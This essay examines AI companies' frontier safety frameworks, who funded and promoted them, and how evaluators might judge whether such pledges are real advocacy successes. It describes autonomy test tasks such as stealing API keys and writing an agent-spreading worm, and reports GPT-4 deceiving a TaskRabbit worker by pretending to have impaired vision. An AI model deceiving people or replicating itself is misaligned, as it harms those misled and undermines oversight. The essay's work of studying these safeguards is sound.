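# Do AI companies' safety frameworks count as a success for the funders and advocates who pushed for them?

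## What is a frontier safety framework, and what did companies promise?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out which severe dangers it will look for in its own models and what it will do if it finds them. These companies are frontier developers, meaning they train models at or near the most capable level of the day. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The names vary. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which was also the early general name for such documents, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework.

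Most of these frameworks leave out everyday concerns about AI, such as bias and misinformation. Anthropic (2023) limited its policy to catastrophes that a model directly causes, on the scale of "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage."

### The parts of a framework

A framework starts with a list of dangers. The most common in METR's comparison are AI that helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research and so speeds up everything else. Some companies add models that can copy themselves from server to server or manipulate people on a large scale.

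For each danger, the company then describes a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model will need stronger safeguards. A model reaches one of the thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* if it significantly helps a non-expert develop a known biological threat, compared with other means. A model that only repeats what a textbook offers does not reach this threshold.

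The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, describes the ideal experiment for finding out whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Determined people with no relevant expertise would try to build and release a weapon, some of them with the model's help, and the company would see whether those people did better than the rest. Nobody can run that experiment, so companies mostly use tests that are much easier than the real task, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on those tests probably cannot coach a novice through the whole job. If it does well, the company has learned much less, and somebody has to judge whether the model has crossed the threshold. A bad score can also mislead, because testers may have failed to get the best out of the model, so many companies also promise to try hard to draw out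 its full abilities.

The safeguards come in two kinds. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Deployment measures limit what users can get from the model while it runs on the company's own computers, by training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring for misuse and restricting who has access.

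Finally, a framework can specify who decides and what happens if the safeguards are not ready in time. All twelve companies in METR's comparison describe deployment safeguards and some form of accountability. Nine set conditions for holding back a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

### One commitment, from test score to pause

An if-then commitment pairs a threshold with a safeguard: if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place. Anthropic's 2023 policy was a series of these commitments. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its own Claude 2 at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Only the second condition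 included a number, so it is the easier example to follow.

The commitment would take effect if a model scored high enough on a test. Anthropic drew up five placeholder tasks, with advice from METR (then called ARC Evals), each meant to take a human expert two to eight hours. In one, the model had to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's programming interface to steal customers' access keys. In another, it had to write a worm that would spread a language-model agent to poorly secured computers. The model got ten tries at each task, with roughly $1,000 of computing per try, and passed the task if it succeeded once. The threshold was half the tasks, which meant passing three of the five.

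Anthropic deliberately set this bar low. It planned to test a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (the computing power that the same model would have needed without any improvement in training methods), and also every three months. It aimed to design the tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided triggering them could therefore grow fourfold before its next test and still be below the dangerous level. The company also could not count refusal training in a model's favour at this stage, because the threshold covered anything a model could do after extra work costing less than 1% of its training budget, which is enough to remove the refusals.

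The "then" part was mainly about security. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to be able to protect the weights well enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal them and a state could do so only at significant expense. It also had to restrict knowledge of its training methods, define level 4, and describe how to test for it. If any of this was not ready, Anthropic would pause training and study the model.

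What happened next depended on what the company found:

- If it judged that the test had been too strict and the model was nowhere near level 3 danger, it would write new tests, amend the policy and carry on.
- If the model really was close, training would stay stopped until the safeguards existed.
- If the model had already overshot, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and executives would meet to consider deleting them.

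Anthropic could deploy the model, even internally, only if it also passed red-teaming, in which world-class experts would spend dozens of hours on each topic trying and failing to get help that could lead to a catastrophe. When it announced the policy, Anthropic distinguished this requirement from a promise merely to do red-teaming, which a company can keep whatever the result.

Anthropic's RSP included a unilateral pause commitment, a promise to stop training or release until safeguards are ready, whatever competitors do. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It also said that another company's dangerous model would not make a dangerous model of its own acceptable. Anthropic called the pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the RSP in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies.

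Anthropic could imagine loosening the restrictions substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards global catastrophe, and after consulting governments and making its case in public as far as possible. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) suggested a broader escape clause, out of concern that cautious companies would slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead. The clause would let a company set its commitments aside and keep scaling if it found the risk from other developers unacceptable and had exhausted its other options, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But the company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

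The weakest part of Anthropic's procedure is arguably the option to declare the test too strict, rather than the emergency exception. There was reason to allow it, since the tests were new and false alarms were likely. But the company would decide whether an alarm had been false at a time when it wanted to resume training. As a procedural check, the board had to approve any change to the policy, and the change had to appear in the public document before it took effect.

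### The other two early frameworks

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which was distinctive in scoring each model twice, from "low" to "critical", in each of four categories of risk. Testers would score the model first without safeguards, including versions tuned for the misuse in question, and then with safeguards on. The score without safeguards determined how tightly OpenAI had to guard the model's weights. The score with safeguards determined whether OpenAI could release the model (only at "medium" or below) or develop it further (only at "high" or below).

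A model that could help anyone who had taken an introductory biology course create a biological threat rates "high" on OpenAI's scale, but the company could still release it if safeguards brought the risk down to "medium". OpenAI noted that limiting access to trusted parties might be enough. This is reasonable up to a point, because the risk to the public depends on what people can actually get out of the model. But it relies heavily on the company's measurement of its own safeguards, and the Carnegie Endowment primer noted that users at the time could use prompts to get around models' restrictions on nearly any task.

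Google DeepMind's framework came out on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit announcement. The company calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It listed five levels of security and four levels of deployment safeguards but did not say which safeguards went with which threshold. Karnofsky pointed out this gap, and the company itself listed it as future work. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) explained in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that the response to a warning sign should take into account "the overall balance of benefits and risks". An outsider could therefore have learned that a Google model had crossed a threshold without knowing what the company had committed to do about it. The stopping rule was also loose. If safeguards were late, Google DeepMind would pause development or release "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests.

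| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Misuse for weapons or cyberattacks; models that act and copy themselves autonomously | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Autonomy; biological threats; cyberattacks; automated AI research |
| When to test | Every 4x in effective compute, and every three months | Every increase of more than 2x in effective compute, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough | Aim of every 6x in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress |
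| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training, delay release | No release above "medium", no further development above "high" | Put on hold, or add protocols |
| Who decides | Board approves changes to the policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board | Chief executive or a delegate; board can overrule | No person or body named |

### The promises to governments

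In addition to their own safety frameworks, companies made two sets of promises to governments. They made the first set to the White House on 21 July 2023, before any company had published a framework. The fact sheet in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), held by AGORA, an online archive of AI policy texts, lists seven original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir.

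The official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight promises under three headings:

- **Safety:** red-team models inside and outside the company, and share information about risks with other companies and governments.
- **Security:** protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws.
- **Trust:** help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

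The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then on the market. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The text sets no thresholds, and a company could find something alarming in its tests and still release the model without breaking any of the eight promises. The Associated Press reported on the day of the announcement that the promises also didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account (*White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, PBS, 2023).

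The Seoul promises went much further. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included most of the White House group, along with Mistral AI from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more companies joined later. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets out three main duties.

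1. Publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next AI summit, which France was to host in early 2025.
2. Set out in it the thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explain how the company chose them, and give specific examples.
3. Do not develop or deploy a model at all "if mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds".

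The companies also agreed to monitor how close their models came to the thresholds, assign people and resources to the work, and report publicly on how they were carrying it out. They could withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree that outweighed the public benefit.

The third duty, never to exceed an intolerable level of risk, is the one that can constrain a company, but how much it does so depends entirely on how the company defines "intolerable" under the second. The Seoul text left each company to set its own thresholds, but called for input from trusted outsiders, including home governments "as appropriate", and for a way to assess whether the thresholds had been breached.

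### What "voluntary" means here

Signing was voluntary, and companies keep much of their discretion after they sign. Each company writes its own framework, and its own staff run most of the tests and judge whether it has complied. At Anthropic, an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer reported to the board each quarter. OpenAI did promise independent audits of its scores, but on a schedule set by its internal advisory group, or when its leadership or board asked for one. Under the Seoul commitments, a company need only explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all". Neither set of promises to governments includes a penalty for breaking them.

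Companies can also change their frameworks. All three of the early frameworks came with notice that they would evolve, and the Seoul signatories reserved the same freedom on condition that they publicly gave their reasons. By April 2026, both Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) had reached version 3.1. There can be good reasons for revision. In 2023 Anthropic was writing rules for models that nobody had built yet, which it called "building the airplane while flying it", and those rules would have become outdated if they could not be changed. But a company can also use a revision to drop a rule it finds inconvenient.

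Few of those involved presented the promises as enough. The Biden administration called its set of voluntary commitments a bridge to government action (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). METR expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks, and proposed RSPs as a first step companies could take quickly while regulation caught up.

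Many AI companies have adopted the safety frameworks that funders and advocates pushed for. Does that count as a success when each company interprets its own promises and can rewrite them?

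## Who pushed for the frameworks, and what did they hope to gain?

METR developed the idea with Holden Karnofsky, who later wrote the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments. In early 2023 Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, advises Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz on which grants to make through their foundation, Good Ventures.

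Open Philanthropy (2023) announced in a newsletter that Karnofsky was taking three months' leave to work on AI safety and would look into standards that, "if adopted, could prevent labs from deploying dangerous AI systems". Alexander Berger explained in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) that he became sole chief executive in July 2023 because Karnofsky had decided to work on AI risk full-time. Karnofsky spent part of 2023 working out responsible scaling policies with METR and pitching them.

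METR was then the evaluations project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit. OpenAI and Anthropic had given it early access to GPT-4 and Claude, and it had tested whether the models could survive on a cloud server, get money and copy themselves. They couldn't, although GPT-4 did persuade a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA by pretending to be a person with impaired vision. Tests like this make a difference only if somebody has decided what to do about a bad result. Giving What We Can, which helps donors choose charities, described the approach METR was contributing to as testing whether a new model could do something catastrophic and, if it could, requiring strong guarantees that it wouldn't. This is the outline of an if-then commitment, which a company can write down as an RSP.

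Karnofsky had a personal stake in the companies he was pitching to. METR disclosed in *Holden Karnofsky*, a short profile on its website, that he was an unpaid adviser, was married to Anthropic's president, and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He joined Anthropic in January 2025, where his main job was its RSP.

### Who paid

The grants to METR and its parent with a public amount and date are these:

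| Date | Source of the money | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Good Ventures, on Open Philanthropy's advice | ARC | $265,000 |
| November 2022 | Good Ventures, on Open Philanthropy's advice | ARC | $1,250,000 over two years |
| 2023 | Longview Philanthropy's public fund | METR, while still part of ARC | $220,000 |
| October 2024 (announced) | Donors to the Audacious Project | METR | About $17 million |

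Open Philanthropy's list includes only two grants to ARC, both for general support. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center*, the record of the larger grant, describes ARC's research on aligning AI with human interests but doesn't mention testing models or company policies. Longview, which advises donors, came closer to funding the frameworks. It recommended a grant to METR because it thought METR's approach, testing models for extreme dangers and requiring guarantees if the tests found any, was one of the most promising and direct ways to influence AI governance.

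METR's large grant came from the Audacious Project, a group of donors housed at TED that includes the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation. The group raised about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration between METR and the research institute RAND, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR's share was for testing whether models can act autonomously and helping companies and governments run such tests.

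By the time METR announced that money, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks and sixteen companies had signed the Seoul commitments. So the biggest known grant can't have paid for the original push. The push seems to have relied on Karnofsky's time and a fairly small budget at ARC, though METR lists many donors without saying what they gave or when.

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have been a major funder of METR. METR names more than a dozen supporters, including Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute, but not Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving. The list ends with "many others", so it doesn't rule out a smaller grant. METR doesn't explain the absence. Karnofsky's marriage is an obvious possible reason, and ARC reportedly avoided Open Philanthropy's money for a time because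 of conflicts of interest.

METR has not taken money from AI companies, but it uses their models for free. Beth Barnes, who leads METR, has acknowledged that it is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", citing the free access and donations from individual employees of AI companies as examples. METR has since stopped accepting donations from employees of frontier developers.

Open Philanthropy spent heavily on the tests that frameworks depend on. Berger reported in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) that it put roughly $25 million in 2024 into better ways of measuring what AI agents can do, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the results to check whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks or cause pandemics. Its call for proposals on AI governance, as copied on the grants-listing site Granted AI, also asks for work on safety practices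 that companies "could volunteer or be required to implement", and gives if-then commitments as an example.

### Karnofsky's three goals

In February 2026 Karnofsky set out what he had hoped RSPs would achieve. He said that he was reporting his own thinking and not necessarily METR's. He had three goals:

1. Force companies to work urgently on safeguards. A company that has called it unsafe to train a model with some ability until a safeguard exists will probably try very hard to have the safeguard ready. The promise doesn't need to be unbreakable for this to work, as long as falling short of its own standard would embarrass the company.
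2. Try out practices that regulation could adopt. If many companies already use a safeguard, or have agreed that it matters, governments will find it easier to require. Karnofsky hoped that voluntary practices would be the minimum for regulation if political will was strong. If it was weak, they might be the best anyone could get.
3. Build agreement about the risks. Many people already wanted to test models for dangerous abilities. Karnofsky hoped RSPs would tie those tests to specific ways that a catastrophe could happen, so that everyone would know whether models were becoming dangerous.

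These are modest aims. Karnofsky said he had never believed that RSPs alone could make the risk from AI very low. He wanted as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of "business pain", and he thought rigid promises could push companies into expensive measures that did little for safety.

He also said that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. He thought a few developers far ahead of the rest might slow down somewhat because of their policies, but the other goals didn't depend on that. He said critics had assumed that a pause was the main goal and then called the whole effort unrealistic.

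Karnofsky published this account on the day Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitment, a change he had helped write and was defending. Giving up that commitment would look like a much smaller loss if a voluntary pause had never been the aim, so his account is worth checking against what he and others wrote in 2023 and 2024.

### What supporters wrote at the time

The earlier writing mostly supports his account of his own aims. METR's first post on RSPs suggested the broad escape clause for companies with incautious competitors, which nobody would have done if their plan depended on companies pausing unilaterally. The post also presented RSPs as a first step towards stricter rules.

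Karnofsky's October 2023 essay, "We're Not Ready", was about pausing AI development, but he expected regulation to achieve most of what he wanted. He said he would have the world pause if it were up to him. Since it wasn't, he saw responsible scaling policies (RSPs) as a compromise that people could support even if they thought the risks were much smaller than he did. Such people would reject an immediate pause but might accept a conditional one. He thought RSPs could produce "wide consensus that pausing under certain conditions would be good", and he expected this wider support to make good regulation easier to get.

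His 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment is easier to misread. It defines if-then commitments as including a delay to development or release if the safeguards need more time, with no exception for when competitors continue. He suggests later that early voluntary commitments could lapse if a developer without similar commitments is close to building more capable models. A reader who remembered only the definition would have expected companies to stop even if their competitors didn't.

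Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, made the most direct link between RSPs and pausing when he argued in October 2023 that RSPs were "pauses done right". An RSP specifies which abilities trigger a halt and which safeguards end it, whereas a plain demand to pause leaves open what would have to happen before development could resume. Hubinger, too, was counting on governments to make the policies binding, and he has since said that his argument always depended heavily on RSPs turning into regulation.

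Anthropic's RSP fits Karnofsky's account least well, because it included a unilateral commitment to pause. People took this commitment seriously. One critic of Anthropic recalled in 2026 that its employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound them to the mast like Ulysses. Karnofsky replied to such complaints that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. But he also wished the original RSP had given less of an impression of unilateral commitments, which he thought were never a good idea.

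Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework, and a voluntary pause was central to what it promised. Such a pause was probably not central to Karnofsky's hopes, so people who judge the push by its promoters' goals will be more lenient than those who judge it by Anthropic's text.

### The objections in 2023

Some people working on AI safety thought RSPs were a mistake from the start. Simeon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, argued in October 2023 that they were risk management done wrong. In established practice, an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable, estimates the risk it is running, and shows that the estimate is below the acceptable level. RSPs don't put numbers on either. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for instance, required security good enough that criminals would be unlikely to steal a level 3 model, but didn't say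 how unlikely. Campos also thought the name "responsible scaling" was misleading because it assumed that scaling could be responsible. He thought the policies would let companies promise more than they delivered.

In defence of RSPs, nobody in 2023 could have credibly estimated the chance that a model would help someone start a pandemic, whereas a company could at least test its models. But Campos had identified a real gap, because without a stated level of acceptable risk, an outsider can check that a company has put a safeguard in place but not whether it is good enough. The Seoul commitments went some way towards his position by asking companies to say which risks would be intolerable, though each company could decide this for itself.

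Other critics pointed out that Anthropic could avoid a pause by rewriting the policy. Hubinger answered a related complaint, that nobody could tell when Anthropic would pause, by saying that the policy stated the conditions. It did, but his answer didn't address the possibility that the policy would change. The main protection against that was that the board had to approve changes, and critics doubted that a board would hold a company to a pause its leaders no longer wanted.

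The disagreement that mattered most for advocates was whether to appeal to governments or to companies. Some wanted to tell governments that AI progress was already too fast. They favoured limits on how much computing power a developer could use to train a model, which is a rough guide to how dangerous the model might be. Such a limit needs no elaborate tests and applies to every company. Supporters of RSPs thought it was too early to ask for this, and preferred to develop the tests and get companies to commit to act on the results.

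Open Philanthropy had its own reasons to hesitate. In 2020 Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its AI governance grantmaking, wrote that he didn't know whether tighter regulation would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it by favouring countries with lower safety standards (quoted in Berger and Oehlsen, *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*). By early 2023 he was confident enough to publish twelve policy ideas, though he still called them tentative.

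Karnofsky argued in 2026 that events had vindicated the indirect route, or at least had weakened the case for the alternative more. He had seen almost no political appetite for limiting the size of training runs. His critics answered that political will has to be built, and that AI companies could have helped by saying plainly that a pause was possible and desirable. This dispute is hard to settle because the critics' approach never got the same backing. If voluntary policies reassured governments that companies were managing the problem, as Campos feared, the strategy Karnofsky was defending may have partly caused the weak appetite for limits.

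### What the funders have claimed

Coefficient Giving has not listed the adoption of safety frameworks among its achievements in any of its main reviews or its later posts on AI.

Open Philanthropy published its review of 2023 after Anthropic and OpenAI had both released frameworks. In it, Alexander Berger, the chief executive, credited the organisation's early work on AI with raising awareness of the risks and contributing to "early steps to reduce them". Those steps could include the frameworks, but he didn't list them among his examples, which were a public statement on extinction risk, the British AI Safety Summit, the US executive order on AI and a meeting between American and Chinese scientists.

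The following year's review is more telling because 2024 was the year of the Seoul commitments. Berger mentioned the Seoul summit only to say that its successor in France had sidelined safety. He called the year's progress on policy "disappointing". He listed "effective industry self-governance" as one of several kinds of work that the governance team supported, but he didn't report a result from it.

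Berger and his colleague Emily Oehlsen came closest to claiming credit in their 2025 essay on the organisation's approach to AI. They gave "the development of the if-then structure for frontier AI safety policies" as an example of valuable work, and named Anthropic, METR, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the Carnegie Endowment and a British government department as contributors. They listed it among work "some but not all of which we have funded", without saying whether they had funded this item. They didn't take credit for the work or say that it had reduced any risk.

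Coefficient Giving's later publications leave frameworks out, even when their purpose is to show donors what philanthropy can do. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists "real wins" including tests for biological and cyber risks, research on keeping control of advanced AI, and training programmes for researchers. In the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the AI entry among the organisation's biggest wins is that it "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security". *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) announced that the organisation was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety that year, and singled out research groups such as Redwood Research and Epoch AI for praise.

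The organisation does count some corporate promises as wins. In the same letter, its chief executive says its work has improved the lives of over 3 billion farm animals, largely by getting companies to commit to better conditions in their supply chains. It may have treated AI frameworks differently because Coefficient Giving paid for the farm animal campaigns and can estimate how many animals they affected, while it has no similar count for the frameworks and seems to have paid for little of the original push. It may also have wanted to avoid taking credit for an idea so closely tied to Karnofsky and Anthropic. These are guesses, because it hasn't explained why it left the frameworks out.

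METR has been more willing to claim some credit. It says it prototyped a way for developers to match their safeguards to their models' measured abilities, and that "many AI developers have since adopted policies built on this idea". It doesn't go on to say that the policies have made AI safer.

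## When does a company's pledge count as a real result of advocacy?

METR's claim is about adoption, which is a step between a grant and a safer world. Evaluators of charities and aid programmes call the whole series of steps a results chain. The OECD's *Managing for sustainable development results*, a guide for governments that give aid, defines each step. Activities are the work an organisation does with its money and staff, and outputs are the products and services the work produces. Outcomes are the short- and medium-term effects of the outputs. Impacts are the larger effects that follow, intended or not.

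A safety framework is an output for the company that publishes it, because the company's own staff wrote it. For METR and its donors it is an outcome, because the company had to decide to act. The OECD notes that organisations have full control over their outputs but only partial control over outcomes. A published framework is therefore better evidence of the advocates' influence than another report of their own would be, but they can claim less of the credit for it.

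| Link | Campaigns for cage-free eggs | The push for AI safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Protest against food companies and meet their executives | Design tests and pitch policies to AI companies |
| Output | Investigations, campaigns, scorecards | METR's proposal for RSPs, the Carnegie Endowment primer |
| Early outcome | A company promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens | A company publishes a framework |
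| Later outcome | The company stops buying them | The company strengthens safeguards or delays a model because of its framework |
| Impact | Hens suffer less | A catastrophe becomes less likely |

A funder's theory of change is its account of how each step leads to the next. A company's publication of a safety framework is a milestone, a step that people can observe long before the impact. With AI, they may never observe the impact, because nobody can point to a catastrophe that didn't happen.

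### How far the evidence has to go

John Mayne, who had worked for Canada's auditor general, developed contribution analysis to evaluate programmes that can't be tested with an experiment. In *Contribution Analysis* (2008), he listed four things an evaluator needs to show before concluding that a programme made a difference. First, the theory of change is plausible, and at least some of the key people accept it. Second, the programme carried out its activities. Third, each expected result in the chain occurred. Fourth, the evaluator has examined other possible causes and has either ruled them out or recognised their share in the result.

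The evaluator writes down the causal question, sets out the theory and its risks, and collects the existing evidence to produce a first version of the "contribution story". The evaluator then looks for the weakest links, gathers more evidence about them and revises the story, several times if necessary.

Mayne doesn't always ask for evidence of every step in the causal chain. Evaluators of a vaccination programme only have to show that it vaccinated people, because earlier programmes have established that the vaccine makes them immune. Advocates of AI safety frameworks can't stop at showing that a company published one. No earlier research shows that publishing a framework makes a company safer, so somebody has to check the later steps directly.

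Another reason to doubt companies' pledges is that an AI company might publish a safety framework to satisfy a government, or its own staff, and change little else. Mayne lists a similar risk in his worked example, a project to improve planning at agricultural research organisations, which might adopt the new methods only partially, "to show interest to donors".

### One event, many causes

Mayne suggests asking whether it is reasonable to conclude that a programme made a difference. Most advocates would like to know what share of a result they caused, but he warns that this question may have no meaningful answer when many factors are at work.

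It is hard to tell how much advocacy contributed to a political outcome. *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Teles and Schmitt, 2011) compares two American campaigns that ended in 2010, one for health care reform and one for a cap on carbon emissions. Both had spent more than a decade preparing, with large budgets, broad coalitions and support from parts of business. Congress passed the health care law, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. The difference may have been mainly luck, in which case a funder who copied the health campaign's tactics would have learned the wrong lesson. Teles and Schmitt also point out that many groups claim to be the decisive force behind a law, but that no single organisation ever is. Looking back on the article in *A shield not a sword*, an interview with the evaluation consultancy Firetail, Teles said that people "almost always overinterpret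 moments of political success".

Safety frameworks similarly have several possible causes. A company that published one in 2024 might have done so because METR had made the case, because governments had asked for it at Seoul, because its competitors already had one, or because its own researchers were worried. If two of these reasons would each have been enough, removing either one changes nothing, so each has a counterfactual effect of zero, even though together they explain the result. If the company instead needed both, removing either would have prevented the framework, so each would get full credit. An evaluator who divides credit into shares that add up to 100% is judging fairness as much as causation.

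### Wins that come undone, and losses that pay off

A win can also be real but temporary. Teles and Schmitt borrow the term "policy durability" from the political scientist Eric Patashnik for whether a reform lasts. American airline deregulation and tradable permits for sulphur dioxide lasted because both reforms set off changes that protected them against strong early opposition. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 seemed just as important when it passed, but was gradually undone over the following years. Congress did reform taxes in 1986, but a funder who recorded the win that year and never followed up would have overstated it.

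Sometimes advocacy gets too little credit. The Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written equality between the sexes into the US constitution, never became law, but the campaign for it led to changes through the courts that achieved much of what its supporters wanted. Similarly, a voluntary pledge can still have an effect after a company withdraws it. If a legislature has meanwhile copied one of the pledge's duties into law, the company must still fulfill that duty. The pledge deserves some of the credit, provided that lawmakers drew on it and wouldn't have written the same rule anyway.

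Early wins can also make a law less likely. Teles and Schmitt warn that a small reform often lets politicians feel they have dealt with a problem and leaves advocates too tired to keep pushing. Simeon Campos has a similar fear about RSPs.

### Five tests

The results chain and the problems with it suggest five tests for a company's pledge.

1. **Substance.** The document exists, and it commits the company to something that an outsider could catch it failing to do.
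2. **Durability.** The commitment is still in force, with its meaning intact, when the situation it was written for arrives.
3. **Costly adherence.** The company does what the document says even when this means a late release, lost revenue or a lead for a competitor.
4. **Changed behaviour.** The company acts differently from how it would have acted without the document.
5. **Contribution.** The advocates helped to bring the document about, or made it stronger or earlier than it would otherwise have been.

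Keeping a pledge is easy to confuse with changing behaviour. A company that promises only what it already does will keep its pledge without changing anything. A company can also break a pledge and still have changed a great deal. If a grocer promised to sell only cage-free eggs and got a quarter of the way, it broke its promise, but many hens may be out of cages because of the pledge.

Teles and Schmitt would probably dislike this list. They think evaluating advocacy takes trained judgement and close knowledge of the politics, and they would rather assess an organisation over many years than score it on one campaign. They have a point about grantees. A funder who backs long shots should expect most of them to fail, and a failed framework wouldn't show that funding METR had been a mistake. But the tests apply to the companies' promises, which the companies published so that people could hold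 them to account.

### Adding up partial success

A pledge can pass several of the tests halfway. The figures in this example are illustrative and don't estimate anything about a real company. Suppose the advocates deserve 30% of the credit for a framework. Half of its promises are substantive, half are still in force, and the company keeps half of them when it is costly to do so. If these are independent of one another, the advocates' share of a full success is:

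0.3 (due to the advocates) × 0.5 (substantive) × 0.5 (still in force) × 0.5 (followed when costly) = 0.0375

The result is less than 4% of a full success, although none of the four estimates is especially pessimistic. The calculation has no separate figure for changed behaviour, because a company that keeps a promise when doing so requires a real sacrifice has probably done something it wouldn't have done otherwise.

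Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) describes a calculation of this kind for a farm animal campaign group, under the pseudonym Feather Forward. Companies that had made pledges after the group's campaigns, or had made progress on earlier pledges, had about 34 million animals in their supply chains at any time. Open Philanthropy gave the group 80% of the credit for national pledges, where it had led the work, and 10% for global pledges, where it had run roughly a tenth of the campaigns. For new pledges, Open Philanthropy usually applied a further adjustment of 40–60%, since somebody would still have to make the companies follow through. The group received credit for 5.4 million animals, about 16% of the original number.

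Credit is easier to divide in that case than it would be for AI. Open Philanthropy says that advocacy groups are the only institutions that push companies to make such pledges, so nearly all the credit goes to one advocate or another. By contrast, governments and AI companies' own staff also wanted safety frameworks.

The multiplication assumes that the factors are independent. Imagine a framework with eight promises, of which four are substantive, four are still in force, and four are ones the company keeps under pressure. If these qualities are unrelated, one promise in eight will have all three, as the calculation assumes. But with the same averages, the same four promises may have all three qualities, in which case half the framework is sound and the advocates' share is 15%. Or the company may have dropped the four substantive promises and kept the four empty ones, in which case nothing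 of value is left and the advocates' share is zero.

It's unclear whether companies are more likely to keep strong promises or weak ones. A company that takes the danger seriously will tend to write strong promises and keep them, but a company under pressure has most reason to drop its strongest promises, because they are the most burdensome. The 30% may not be constant either, because advocates probably deserve more credit for promises a company resisted than for those it made willingly. An evaluator should therefore track individual promises from the first version of a framework to the latest, rather than score the document as a whole.

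### What adoption says about the plan

Partial credit reflects what a pledge has achieved so far. A funder also needs to know whether the whole plan is likely to work, and should treat adoption as evidence about that. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a plan has a 30% chance of working, meaning that the frameworks end up making severe harm noticeably less likely. Companies are 90% likely to adopt frameworks if the plan will work, and still 60% likely to if it won't, because a framework is good publicity and fairly easy to write.

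Out of 1,000 such plans, 300 will work. Companies adopt frameworks under 270 of those 300 and under 420 of the 700 that fail, so about 39% of the 690 plans with adoption work. Adoption therefore raises the chance that a plan will work by only nine percentage points, because companies would probably have adopted frameworks even under a failing plan. If they were only 20% likely to do so, adoption would raise the chance to about 66%.

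Now suppose the companies later weaken their frameworks, which is 30% likely if the plan is going to work and 70% likely if it isn't. Weakening happens in 81 of the 270 cases where the plan works and in 294 of the 420 where it doesn't. The chance that the plan works is now 81 out of 375, or about 22%. After seeing companies adopt frameworks and then weaken them, the funder should be less hopeful than before any company had adopted one.

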